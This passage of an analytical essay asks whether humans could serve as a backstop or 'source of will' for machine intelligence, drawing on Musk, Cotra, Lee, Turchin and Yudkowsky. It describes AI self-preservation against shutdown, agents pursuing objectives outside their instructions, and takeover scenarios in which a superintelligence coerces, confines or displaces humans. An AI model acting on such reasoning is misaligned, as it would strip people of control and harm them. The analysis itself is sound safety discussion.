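In the pandemic scenario, the disaster harms people, who are the backstop, but doesn't directly damage the machines. If the machines could run without people, they would be the backstop for humanity. At present they can't, because people operate the power stations, deliver the fuel and replace broken parts. If too many of these workers fell ill, the machines would stop, and the same illness would keep people from restarting them. As long as machine intelligence depends on people in this way, people are more a part of the system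 than a backstop for it.

Numbers alone would not be the problem. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would leave about 820 million, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. Rare skills are more vulnerable. If *n* people have a skill and each dies with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them survives is

$$1-d^{\,n}.$$

With 20 holders and a 90% death rate, the chance that at least one holder survives is about 88%. If restarting some industry takes ten such skills, each with its own 20 holders, the chance that all ten skills survive is only about 27%. With 100 holders of each skill, it is over 99.9%. Teaching rare skills to more people would therefore greatly strengthen the reserve and cost far less than a city on Mars.

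The safeguard is exposed to the same loss if only a few people know how to correct the machines. A source of will needs fewer survivors, since one person can give a machine an aim as easily as a billion can. But the machines might not treat that person's instructions as authoritative, and the last few survivors might not have good aims.

A superintelligence with its own robots and power plants no longer needs people to keep it running, so they can't stop it by refusing to work or cutting off the electricity. They can correct it only if its makers built it to accept correction, or if it chooses to. Musk doubts that people will keep this kind of control. He told The Economist in July 2026 that they would probably not be in charge within ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI*. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) summarizes his argument on the podcast *The Builders* in October, six weeks before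 the Tablet interview, that it was not feasible in engineering terms for people to control everything. He expected a superintelligence to watch people from a distance without actively ruling them, as people do with chimpanzees in a nature reserve. If he is right, people can't be relied on as a safeguard against a superintelligence, even though that is where they would be most needed.

How useful people would be as a backstop depends on what they have left. Musk told Axios that humans had pushed other primates into small habitats, and that the same could happen to humans. Mountain gorillas have survived human civilisation, but they could not restore the electricity if it collapsed. People confined to a comfortable park would be in a similar position after a few generations, however resilient they were.

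People might still matter as a source of will, though perhaps only at the beginning. In the Tablet interview, Musk recalled an idea from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico to give AI the goal of maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. A machine built this way would carry out a human aim, but its makers would have chosen that aim once, and later generations might have no way to change it. In Musk's favourite picture of the future, from Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish, so the machines, rather than people, are the safeguard.

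Forgetting how to make chips causes no trouble while the machines work. People could direct machines without that knowledge, much as patients tell doctors what they want from treatment without knowing how to make an antibiotic. They could also remain a safeguard, because stopping a machine that is doing harm doesn't require knowing how to make its parts.

The reserve would be in trouble as soon as something destroyed the chips. People could still farm, and Musk's archives might help them relearn the rest, but building a working chip factory takes much more than a description of one, and each chipmaking specialist depends on machines that other specialists make. If the surviving chips lasted ten years and relearning took 30, people would have no working computers for 20 years. During that time they would have no machines to correct or direct, and they would have to keep relearning without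 AI's help.

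## Whether people are less brittle than silicon

In his 2024 post, Musk treated people as a backstop because he considered them "less brittle than silicon". This supports his conclusion only if some plausible event would end machine intelligence but leave enough capable people to rebuild it, or at least to carry on without it. That condition is hard to meet. A two-week data centre outage wouldn't end machine intelligence, because the owners could switch the data centre back on, and survivors of a larger disaster couldn't repair a power grid if they were unable to feed themselves.

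Silicon can be brittle in at least three senses: hardware breaks, software can fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the industry that makes the hardware may need many years to recover from a disaster. A machine can be brittle in one of these senses but not the others.

### Chips that break

Companies that train large models log every interruption, so there is good data on how often the hardware fails. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and hardware caused 78% of the stops, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because software restarted the job automatically.

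The individual chips were much more reliable than this makes them sound. The average running time per chip between interruptions was

$$\frac{54 \times 16{,}384}{419} \approx 2{,}100$$

days, or nearly six years. The run stopped so often because the chips worked in lockstep, so one failure halted all of them. A company that could open only when all 16,384 of its employees were well would hardly ever open.

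Larger clusters stop more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to ten minutes, which left only eight of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. They divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each of which trains its own copy of the model and regularly exchanges results with the others. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%, so much of the apparent fragility came from the way engineers had arranged the work.

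Some faults still need a person. A damaged chip can return wrong numbers without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. On a Meta cluster of about 32,000 chips, corrupted or impossible numbers caused 37 interruptions, which Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly jumped to enormous values.

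Failures like these can't end machine intelligence as long as people keep replacing the parts. IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed a repair by the supplier, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If a share *f* of the machines fails each month and nobody repairs any of them, the share still working after *n* months is

$$(1-f)^n.$$

Half the machines would be gone after about 34 months at the lower rate and 14 months at the higher one. After ten years, 9% would be left at the lower rate and 0.2% at the higher one. The real decline might be slower, since some failures need only a restart. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Still, an unattended stock of chips would probably dwindle within a few years, even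 with a steady supply of electricity.

### Software and supply chains

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to make software cope with unusual situations. In a debate with METR's Ajeya Cotra (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, says that Waymo's robotaxi software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

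Copies of a model share its blind spots, so a single unfamiliar situation or piece of malicious code could make millions of them fail at once. But operators can usually undo a software failure by loading an earlier version, and they can keep copies of a model in many countries. The brittleness of software is a good reason to have people supervise it, but it gives little reason to expect machine intelligence to end.

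The supply chain is a more serious weakness. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Cotra describes TSMC as the bottleneck even for AI companies that design their own chips. New plants take years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips and could send experienced staff from Taiwan.

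Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know how to deal with the quirks of particular machines and much of this knowledge is hard to write down.

A war or an earthquake that destroyed TSMC's plants in Taiwan would cut off most of the supply of new chips, but it wouldn't damage chips already running in data centres elsewhere. At IBM's failure rates, half of those chips would stop working in perhaps one to three years, and in the meantime the rest of the world could work on replacement plants. The loss would be permanent only if something also prevented people from rebuilding. Lee's example is partly about human fragility too, since the knowledge lost in it was in people's heads.

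### Solar storms

A severe solar storm could stop machines without directly harming people. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments*, by the British experts Hapgood, Horne and Angling (2026), cites estimates that a storm as large as the Carrington Event of 1859, which gave telegraph operators electric shocks, has a 3% to 12% chance of occurring in any given decade. Over a century, the chance is 26% to 72%.

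Such a storm is therefore quite likely to happen eventually, but it probably wouldn't end machine intelligence. Hapgood and colleagues cite growing evidence that the most intense currents span at most a few hundred kilometres. These currents can burn out transformers, which take one to two months to replace if there is a spare elsewhere in the country, and much longer if the operator has to order a new one. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025) expects disruption to last days or weeks in the worst case, although one of its geophysicists warns that the power industry is not prepared for a storm this intense.

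A study summarised by Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, estimates that a once-in-250-years storm would cut off power to up to 5 million Americans, about 1.5% of the population. It puts the economic cost at $1.81 billion a day. An earlier version, *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024), gave $6 billion to more than $10 billion, so these estimates are still very uncertain. The researchers want future work to examine how one failure in the grid sets off others, which could make the outages much larger.

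Recent geomagnetic storms have been too weak to settle the question. The one in May 2024 was the largest for over 20 years, but *The May 2024 geomagnetic storm* (Horne, Angling and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the kind expected about once in 12.5 years. New Zealand's grid operator followed a plan that reduced storm-induced currents by up to half in some places, and had no outages. Britain had none either, but nobody has established how strong a current would cause one there.

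Solar eruptions can also affect chips directly. A burst of energetic particles from the Sun produces neutrons in the atmosphere, and these cause errors in electronics at ground level. Hapgood and colleagues estimate that a once-in-150-years burst would increase this radiation 200-fold in London, and a once-in-1,000-years burst 1,000-fold. Unprotected computers would make far more errors, and some high-voltage components could burn out. But the bursts last one to 12 hours, so most data centres could presumably restart afterwards.

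On this evidence, even a very severe storm would leave many data centres running. To end machine intelligence, an event would have to cut off electricity almost everywhere and keep it off until the chips and the skills to make them were gone. An outage that wide and long would also threaten the food supply.

### What people need to keep going

The human body has some advantages over machines. As Lee points out, it can work for decades with the right inputs, and a cut finger heals. A robot prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A person uses roughly 100 watts, supplied by food, while a single H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. People can also reproduce without mines or factories, though a newborn needs about 20 years to become an engineer. Because people are spread across the world, no local disaster can reach them all.

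Most people depend on industry for their food. Modern harvests need machinery, fertiliser and pesticides, as Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues explain in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024). The engineer David Denkenberger, who co-wrote the paper, helped to found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to keep people alive when this system breaks down.

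Denkenberger also worked on *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025), which compares two kinds of disaster that reduce world harvests by the same amount. In the first, an event such as an extreme solar storm or a pandemic disables infrastructure around the world, and most countries lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. A country that normally imports 40% of its food would lose 10% to 20% of its supply from lost imports, on top of any losses on its own farms. In the second, an event such as a nuclear war blocks sunlight and cools the planet. Jehn and colleagues expect this to disrupt trade more, because the losses are less evenly spread.

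A nuclear war could deprive people of food and machines of spare parts. ALLFED's *Catastrophic risks to food* says it could destroy up to about 90% of the world's food production. Machines don't need food, and someone could store copies of an AI model in a vault that would outlast a nuclear winter, but the copies would do nothing until somebody had a working computer to run them on. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) argues that such a war could also break supply chains, causing industry to collapse far from where the bombs fell.

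Sometimes machines would be the backstop for people. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States could feed itself if it lost all its crops, fishing and foreign trade but kept its infrastructure. The scenario is deliberately unrealistic, since almost anything that destroyed all farming would do other damage too. In it, people would survive only by using the remaining industry to make food in other ways.

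Even a catastrophic famine need not end civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the length of a collapse from whether people can recover, because recovery may still be possible after centuries. But the length matters a great deal for a human backstop. If recovery took 200 years, people might eventually build thinking machines again, but they would have to reinvent most of the technology because hardly any of today's chips and disks would still work.

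People can prepare to recover faster. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that repeatedly collapse and rebuild, based on how much of their abilities survives a collapse and how long recovery takes to start. Stores of essential knowledge improve both. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, which holds more than a million seed samples, would help people start farming again. ALLFED lists more immediate measures, such as moving crops to places where they would still grow, farming seaweed, and adapting cars to generate electricity from wood gas. A model like this can't show how likely recovery is, but it suggests that people's resilience depends partly on preparation.

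### When one cause takes both

Grid operators keep spare transformers, which works well as long as only a few break at a time. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warns that a very large solar storm could break many at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables both a system and its backup. People and machines could also fail together this way.

Suppose that human and machine intelligence each have a 1% chance of loss in a given century. This number is only for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If a share *β* of each risk comes from one common cause, and *p* is the total risk to each, the chance of losing both is approximately

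$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

| Share of each risk from the common cause | Chance of losing both | Compared with independent losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | the same |
| 1% | 0.02% | twice as high |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 times as high |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 times as high |
| All | 1% | 100 times as high |

When half of each risk is shared, nearly all of the chance of losing both comes from the common cause, so making people tougher against everything else barely reduces it. Halving the risk that affects only people would lower the chance from 0.5025% to 0.50125%, while halving the shared risk would cut it roughly in half.

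People and machines currently share much of their risk because machines still need people, so even a pandemic could end both. Better protection for the machines can't change this unless they can also operate without people.

### How long machines would run alone

If everyone died tomorrow, most AI systems would probably stop within days or weeks, because they would lose electricity before their chips wore out. Power stations would run out of fuel or shut down for safety, and backup generators would run only until their tanks were empty. Some solar panels and dams might keep producing electricity for longer, but eventually something would break that only a person could fix.

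Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines the milestone at which this would change. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To stay switched on, they would have to use robots to maintain power plants, cables and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on the wafers and build new data centres. Cotra adds that they might have to protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. Even a brilliant AI would stop running after people died if it had depended on them for all the physical work.

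Such machines might not need to start with the whole of modern industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a 2016 paper by NASA researchers on starting a robotic industry on the Moon. In the baseline case, rockets would launch 41 tonnes in total. The robots would start with fairly basic equipment and build up in stages until they could make chips. This is only a proposal, however, and making chips is the last and hardest stage.

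No major part of the economy can yet run without people. In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says a sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything in it by themselves, however slowly. Farming has not reached it. She guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without people, because the combine harvesters would stand idle. Even in AI research, she thinks agents working alone would probably get stuck within weeks, although she wouldn't be shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy.

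Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and could arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee and Cotra disagree most about the physical world. Lee recalls a visit six years earlier to Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch on a university campus. The robots worked well and needed no technological breakthrough, yet they still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots lack good enough hands and break down too easily. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or even a billion of them. Cotra thinks poor control software limits today's robots more than poor bodies do, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful.

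A calculation supports Lee's estimate of the manufacturing time. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. To reach 100 million in ten years, output would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year. Durability matters as much. Keeping 100 million robots at work would take 5.2 billion replacements a year if each lasted a week, but only 20 million a year if each lasted five years.

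In reply to Lee's point about unwritten knowledge in chip plants, Cotra argues that chips are so profitable that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on what those workers do, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots and invent small machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. If she is right, the number of robots is a poor guide to when AI will become self-sufficient. But full self-sufficiency requires automating the whole supply chain, including mining and cable repair, where automation is less profitable than in chip plants, so it will probably come well after AI surpasses people at office work.

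The number of people needed to sustain AI will fall long before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine this number eventually falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the physical work. Lee doubts it could fall that far, because the remaining human tasks are spread across the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine.

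Self-sufficiency would weaken the case for a human backstop, but not simply because machines would no longer need people. Suppose again that disasters affecting only machines have a 1% chance of ending machine intelligence, and that disasters affecting only people have a 1% chance of ending humanity. As long as machines need people, either kind ends machine intelligence, so its total risk is about 2%. In about half of those cases, people survive and can rebuild it.

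Once machines can survive without people, their risk falls to 1%, and people could still help in nearly all of those cases. But robots that can repair a grid and build chips would also recover from many disasters without human help. If this reduced the machines' risk to 0.1%, people would be needed only a tenth as often.

Self-sufficiency would also remove a protection that people now have. Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. The danger could start earlier, when AI still needs people, but only a few. If AI depends on tens of millions of workers, it needs the cooperation of much of society, but if it depends on a few thousand, she worries that it could get by with people it had coerced or who had willingly sided with it.

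## Humans as a source of will, and whether machines would keep them

Once machines can repair and copy themselves, they no longer need human labour. In his 2024 post, Musk named something else people might provide, "a source of will". He didn't explain the phrase there, but he had used it three months earlier, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him what use humans would be to a superintelligent species.

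### A clever layer that serves a simple one

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk bases his answer on how he thinks the brain works. The limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain, produces desires for things like food and sex. The cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter, yet Musk sees it as "largely in service to the limbic system". His main evidence is how much thought people put into finding sexual partners. He describes phones and computers as a third layer that serves the other two, as dating apps do. He had already described them that way to Axios in 2018. A superintelligence would extend this third layer, and in a "benign scenario" it might simply be "trying to make the human limbic system happy".

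These roles overlap in the real brain, where the cortex also takes part in wanting things and the limbic system also takes part in learning. Musk conceded to Fridman that some goals are "cerebral", such as his wish to understand the universe. But his argument relies only on the idea that something can be much cleverer than whatever it works for, not on the anatomy.

People could be a source of will for machines in three ways. They could be the origin of a machine's aims, like the founder of a charitable foundation who chose its purpose and has since died. They could keep supplying new aims, like the applicants who propose projects to the foundation. Or they could have the authority to decide which aims count, like the trustees, who choose which projects to fund and can change the rules or dismiss the director.

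Being the source of a machine's aims gives people very little protection. Evolution produced the sex drive because sex led to children, but as Musk points out, most sex today has nothing to do with having children. People kept the desire and use contraception to avoid pregnancy. A machine could likewise keep pursuing aims it got from people long after they were gone.

Musk seems to imagine that people will keep wanting things and machines will keep providing them. That would require living people, but only if the machines already aim to satisfy them. His "benign scenario" assumes that aim, so it can't also be a reason to expect machines to have it.

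### Where a machine's aims come from

The best argument for Musk's claim is that capability doesn't determine goals. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that reason shows people how to get what they want but can't by itself make them want anything. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies a similar idea to machines. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) summarises it as the claim that intelligence and final goals are logically independent. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence could turn everything, including people, into paperclips without making an error of reasoning. If he is right, a machine can't find its purpose just by becoming cleverer, so the purpose has to come from somewhere else.

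*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to think that the will behind AI comes from people. Living things die unless they keep obtaining energy and repairing themselves, and natural selection has turned this need into drives. A language model has no such drives. If its electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen calls these models "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from others. He also argues that developers and users select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it servile, whereas evolution made animals compete for dominance.

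Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from text. He thinks they need those values to judge which consequences of their actions are relevant, since no computer could work through them all. If he is right, AI's aims would originate with people, but living people would be less necessary as a source of them, because the machine would already contain much of what people care about.

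The main objection is that training can also produce aims that nobody chose, because several different aims can earn the same score. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple program to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, it went on collecting far more than it could use, because it had learned to collect keys rather than to open chests.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that no known case comes close to the kind of failure that would threaten humanity, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. This is a fair description of the published examples. Any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests, but if Hume is right, understanding a goal doesn't guarantee pursuing it. A smoker, for example, can explain why smoking is a mistake and still smoke.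 METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had pursued an objective outside their instructions that July.

Heylighen's point about electricity is also less reassuring about agents than about chatbots. An agent with a week-long task can't finish it if someone switches it off partway through, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it has no drive to survive. It doesn't have to calculate every consequence of its actions to find that reason. Hume and Bostrom show at most that a machine's aims need a source, and that source can be an accident of training.

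### Too slow to give orders

Musk worries that people express their will too slowly. He says a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while an AI might manage terabits, so for the AI, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". At one bit per second each, 8.2 billion people would together produce 8.2 gigabits per second, less than a hundredth of a terabit. Musk wants Neuralink's implants to raise the rate, and Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)* quotes him as saying this could "better align collective human will with AI".

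An order can be as short as "Stop," which fits in a few bytes. People need a faster connection to a machine mostly to find out what it is doing and whether it has understood them. An implant might help with that if the brain could process the information fast enough.

Faster communication also wouldn't create a collective will where there isn't one. When Fridman mentioned the wish to alleviate suffering, Musk replied, "Not everybody does." Somebody has to choose between conflicting wishes, which takes authority as well as desires. People would need authority even to reject a bad interpretation of a wish they all shared. Heylighen recalls AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence that aims to maximise human happiness, measures it by counting smiles, and fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Likewise, a machine that took Musk's wording literally could keep every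 limbic system happy with drugs.

### Whether value needs a nervous system

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that people should keep this authority even if AI surpasses them at almost everything. His argument has five steps:

1. The central nervous system lets people feel pain, fear, joy and love.
2. Only a being with such feelings can fully understand what its actions do to others.
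3. A lasting system of ethics requires this understanding.
4. Nobody can manufacture or simulate a nervous system, because it has to grow.
5. AI can therefore never be fit to lead, even if it becomes conscious.

Stewart compares AI to a psychopath, who can imitate empathy without feeling it. But psychopaths have nervous systems that grew in the usual way, so a nervous system isn't enough for ethics. It may not be necessary either, since a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know that it is agonising and treat the patient accordingly. Stewart would say the doctor has at least felt other pain. That is true, but he needs to show that no other kind of knowledge could make someone act well.

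He also worries that an AI without feelings could abandon its ethics "within a processing cycle". That would be dangerous, but the problem is how stable its ethics are, and he admits that people under stress also put their own interests first.

His most damaging concession is that an AI facing shutdown might take "active and desperate measures" to prevent it, which means that, on his account, a machine can pursue an aim without feeling anything. If the rest of his argument is sound, people should have the final say because they are the ones who can suffer. That would be a good reason for people to keep authority, but it might not affect what an unfeeling machine does.

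### Insurance against failure

An indifferent machine might still keep people because they were useful. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, collects reasons of this kind and addresses them to the AI, hoping it will read them early in its development. He argues that a machine should be wary of killing everyone because it could never reverse that decision, whereas it could always reconsider sparing them. People might also be useful in ways that a young AI can't foresee.

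Keeping humans would also take few resources. Turchin allows ten tonnes of material per person for a space habitat, so all of humanity would need about 100 billion tonnes, or one part in 60 billion of the Earth's mass. He estimates that his message has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who uses the name A. Nobody comes closer to Musk's backstop. In this scenario, a superintelligence keeps people as caretakers who can repair it if a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse disables its own systems. The argument needs four premises:

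1. The machine could fail in a way that it can't repair.
2. People would survive the failure, and would be able and willing to restart the machine.
3. They would add something that other backups, such as a second machine of a different design, don't provide as cheaply.
4. They would be more likely to save the machine than to destroy it.

The third premise is probably the weakest. A. Nobody concedes that a superintelligence could almost certainly design its own replacements for human caretakers, and considers the whole scenario unlikely. Still, people might fail for different reasons than any machine would, so a cautious superintelligence could want to keep them as an extra layer of protection.

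The fourth premise matters more than the cost of keeping people. Let *p* be the chance that people save the machine from permanent loss, *r* the chance that they cause such a loss, and *c* the cost of keeping them as a share of everything the machine has. Keeping them is worthwhile if

$$p > r + c.$$

Turchin puts *c* at about 10<sup>−11</sup>, so whether the machine benefits from keeping people depends almost entirely on whether *p* is greater than *r*. If people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the machine (*p*) and a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it (*r*), it would be better off without them even if keeping them took no resources.

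Turchin answers that an attack on humanity would provoke the resistance it was meant to prevent, and that the machine could instead protect itself by becoming indestructible. This is a good argument against starting a war, but a machine could also reduce the danger by keeping fewer people and controlling them, and they would be hardly less useful as insurance.

Suppose it keeps 20 separate communities of 10,000 people, and each has an even chance of surviving a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

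$$1-0.5^{20} \approx 0.999999.$$

Keeping the other eight billion people could raise this by at most one in a million. One community might be too small to restart an industry, but Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, which is still only about 1% of humanity or less. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a forum post that argues the machine's side, accepts some of the reasons for keeping "some humans around", but not for keeping anywhere near the present number.

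The survivors also wouldn't have to be free. A. Nobody describes a small population whose births the AI controls and whose upbringing leaves them unable to imagine another life. The AI couldn't take this control too far, because people who can't think for themselves are no use in an emergency, but a ship's crew can be resourceful without having any say in where the ship goes. A commenter on an earlier post with the same main title, *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, doubted that such arguments would lead an AI to maintain "lives worth living", and feared that they might replace the risk of extinction with a risk of lasting misery.

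### Depending on each other

A. Nobody also suggests that the AI could make itself people's only source of comfort, security and essential supplies, so that they would want to keep it running. This undermines their value as insurance against its failure, because people who depend on the AI for food may starve when it fails, while those who can feed themselves have less reason to restart it. The AI would have to leave people able to survive a failure but much worse off, and that balance would be hard to maintain for centuries.

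AI's dependence on people does protect them today, but only until machines become self-sufficient.

Competition could make machines less likely to keep humans. The Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* compares two imaginary countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country tries to grant its people's every wish, while the other spends less on them and more on technology, so it grows stronger and may eventually take over the first. By Turchin's figures, a machine with access to the whole solar system could keep everyone alive without falling behind its rivals. But early on, when machines would still be competing for the same land and power stations, using resources to support people could put a machine at a serious disadvantage.

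The article also gives the more hopeful example of bacteria, which didn't disappear when animals evolved. Some of them now live comfortably inside animals' guts. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so they might go to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people.

### Trade with a stronger partner

Economists have another reason to expect the strong to tolerate the weak. In the nineteenth century, David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should specialise in its comparative advantage, the work for which it gives up the least other output. An AI system and a person could therefore both gain by dividing report writing and pump repair between them, even if the AI system were better at both.

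| | Reports per hour | or pumps per hour | Reports given up for each pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up five reports for each pump it repairs, while the person gives up only half a report. Both are better off if the AI gives her two reports for each pump she repairs. In an hour, she can repair two pumps and receive four reports, instead of the one she could have written. The AI gives up four reports for the two repairs, instead of ten.

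The gain may still be too small to live on. An hour of her work saves the AI only six minutes, the time it would need for two pumps. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, nobody has a reason to pay her more than ten cents an hour. *On comparative advantage and AGI* therefore raises the question of how people who own no capital would survive.

Ricardo's model also assumes a fixed number of workers on each side, whereas an AI company can make more workers if it has the resources. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI were a cheaper and perfect substitute for people, it would make more sense to use the resources that keep people alive to run more AI. Another replied that perfect substitution is "a very big if", and it is, since customers may prefer a human nurse or priest, although a machine indifferent to people wouldn't share those preferences.

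In the example, suppose that the land, energy and materials that support the person for an hour could run the AI for 15 minutes instead. They would be worth 25 reports to it, while trading with her gains it only six. Let *R* be the value of the resources, *g* the gain from trade and *k* the cost of taking the resources by force. Taking them is more profitable than trading if

$$R-k>g.$$

Here the AI gains more by trading only if taking the resources would mean losing more than 19 reports. Police, armies and the machines' need for human cooperation make *k* very high now. It would be much lower for a self-sufficient machine stronger than every government.

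Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection with a calculation about sunlight. The Earth blocks about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the light that leaves the Sun. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that share of the light. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks. Ricardo's law also does not ensure that people can buy the sunlight. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the law never guaranteed that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived, or that Europeans would profit more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

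Yudkowsky and Turchin agree that keeping people would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. Turchin concludes that even a slight use for people would justify keeping them, while Yudkowsky replies that the small amount needed is not itself a reason to spend it. Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault is a little unfair, because Arnault doesn't kill strangers for $77 either, and many rich people give away far more. But people show this restraint or generosity because they care about other people, the law or their reputation, and an indifferent machine need not care about any of these.

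### A curious machine, or a kind one

Musk hopes to build machines that do care. He told Fridman that understanding the universe was of great interest to him "and hopefully to the AI", and he has long argued that a curious AI would keep people because they make the universe more interesting. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, he said people couldn't expect to stay in charge for long, but that he planned to build AI that would help them flourish. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, calls the plan "dangerously flimsy".

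Curiosity alone wouldn't make people safe. Scientists are curious about mice, yet they cage and dissect them. A curious machine could learn a lot from a few thousand people, including by experiments that no ethics committee would allow. It might also prefer records to living people. Turchin estimates that all the information about humanity would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material. Musk himself told Fridman that even a benign AI would "get bored waiting" for people to finish speaking.

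A machine that cared about people for their own sake would be much better. It could want all eight billion of them to live well and make their own choices, whereas keeping people as insurance or out of curiosity doesn't require that. But if developers could reliably build such a machine, people wouldn't need to be useful to it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that training produces this concern, or that a machine would keep it while redesigning itself.

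### A safeguard without control

When Musk predicted in July 2026 that people would probably lose control within ten years, The Economist's interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. According to *Elon Musk on AI*, he replied only that the risk was "not zero". He saw no way to stop the progress of AI and robots, and said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. His remark in December that people should remain a last safety net is hard to reconcile with this if he meant a safeguard against a machine that is still running, because people would have to be able and willing to stop it.

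Musk expects people to lose control because AI would exceed them in intelligence as they exceed chimpanzees. This conflicts with his picture of the brain, in which a much smarter cortex works for the limbic system. If both comparisons are right, a difference in intelligence can't by itself determine which serves the other.

A more important difference may be that the limbic system and the cortex share a body and can't survive apart, whereas people and chimpanzees live separately and compete for the same forests. Today's AI is closer to another layer of the brain, because people build it, run it and give it most of its tasks. A self-sufficient AI would be more like a separate species. Musk also describes resisting an instinct as a "cortical override", so even within one brain the limbic system doesn't always direct the cortex.

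People without control over a machine could still point out its mistakes, much as a patient can warn a surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong leg. The warning helps because the surgeon also wants to operate on the right leg. People could catch errors that worked against the machine's own aims, but they couldn't correct a machine whose aims were wrong. If its makers had built it to accept correction even then, people would still have control where it mattered most.

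Losing control would also make people a less reliable reserve, because the machines would decide whether people kept the farmland, tools and training they would need. A machine that wrongly predicted it could never fail would have no reason to let people keep them, so people could be unprepared if it did fail.

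## Whether people could still take over

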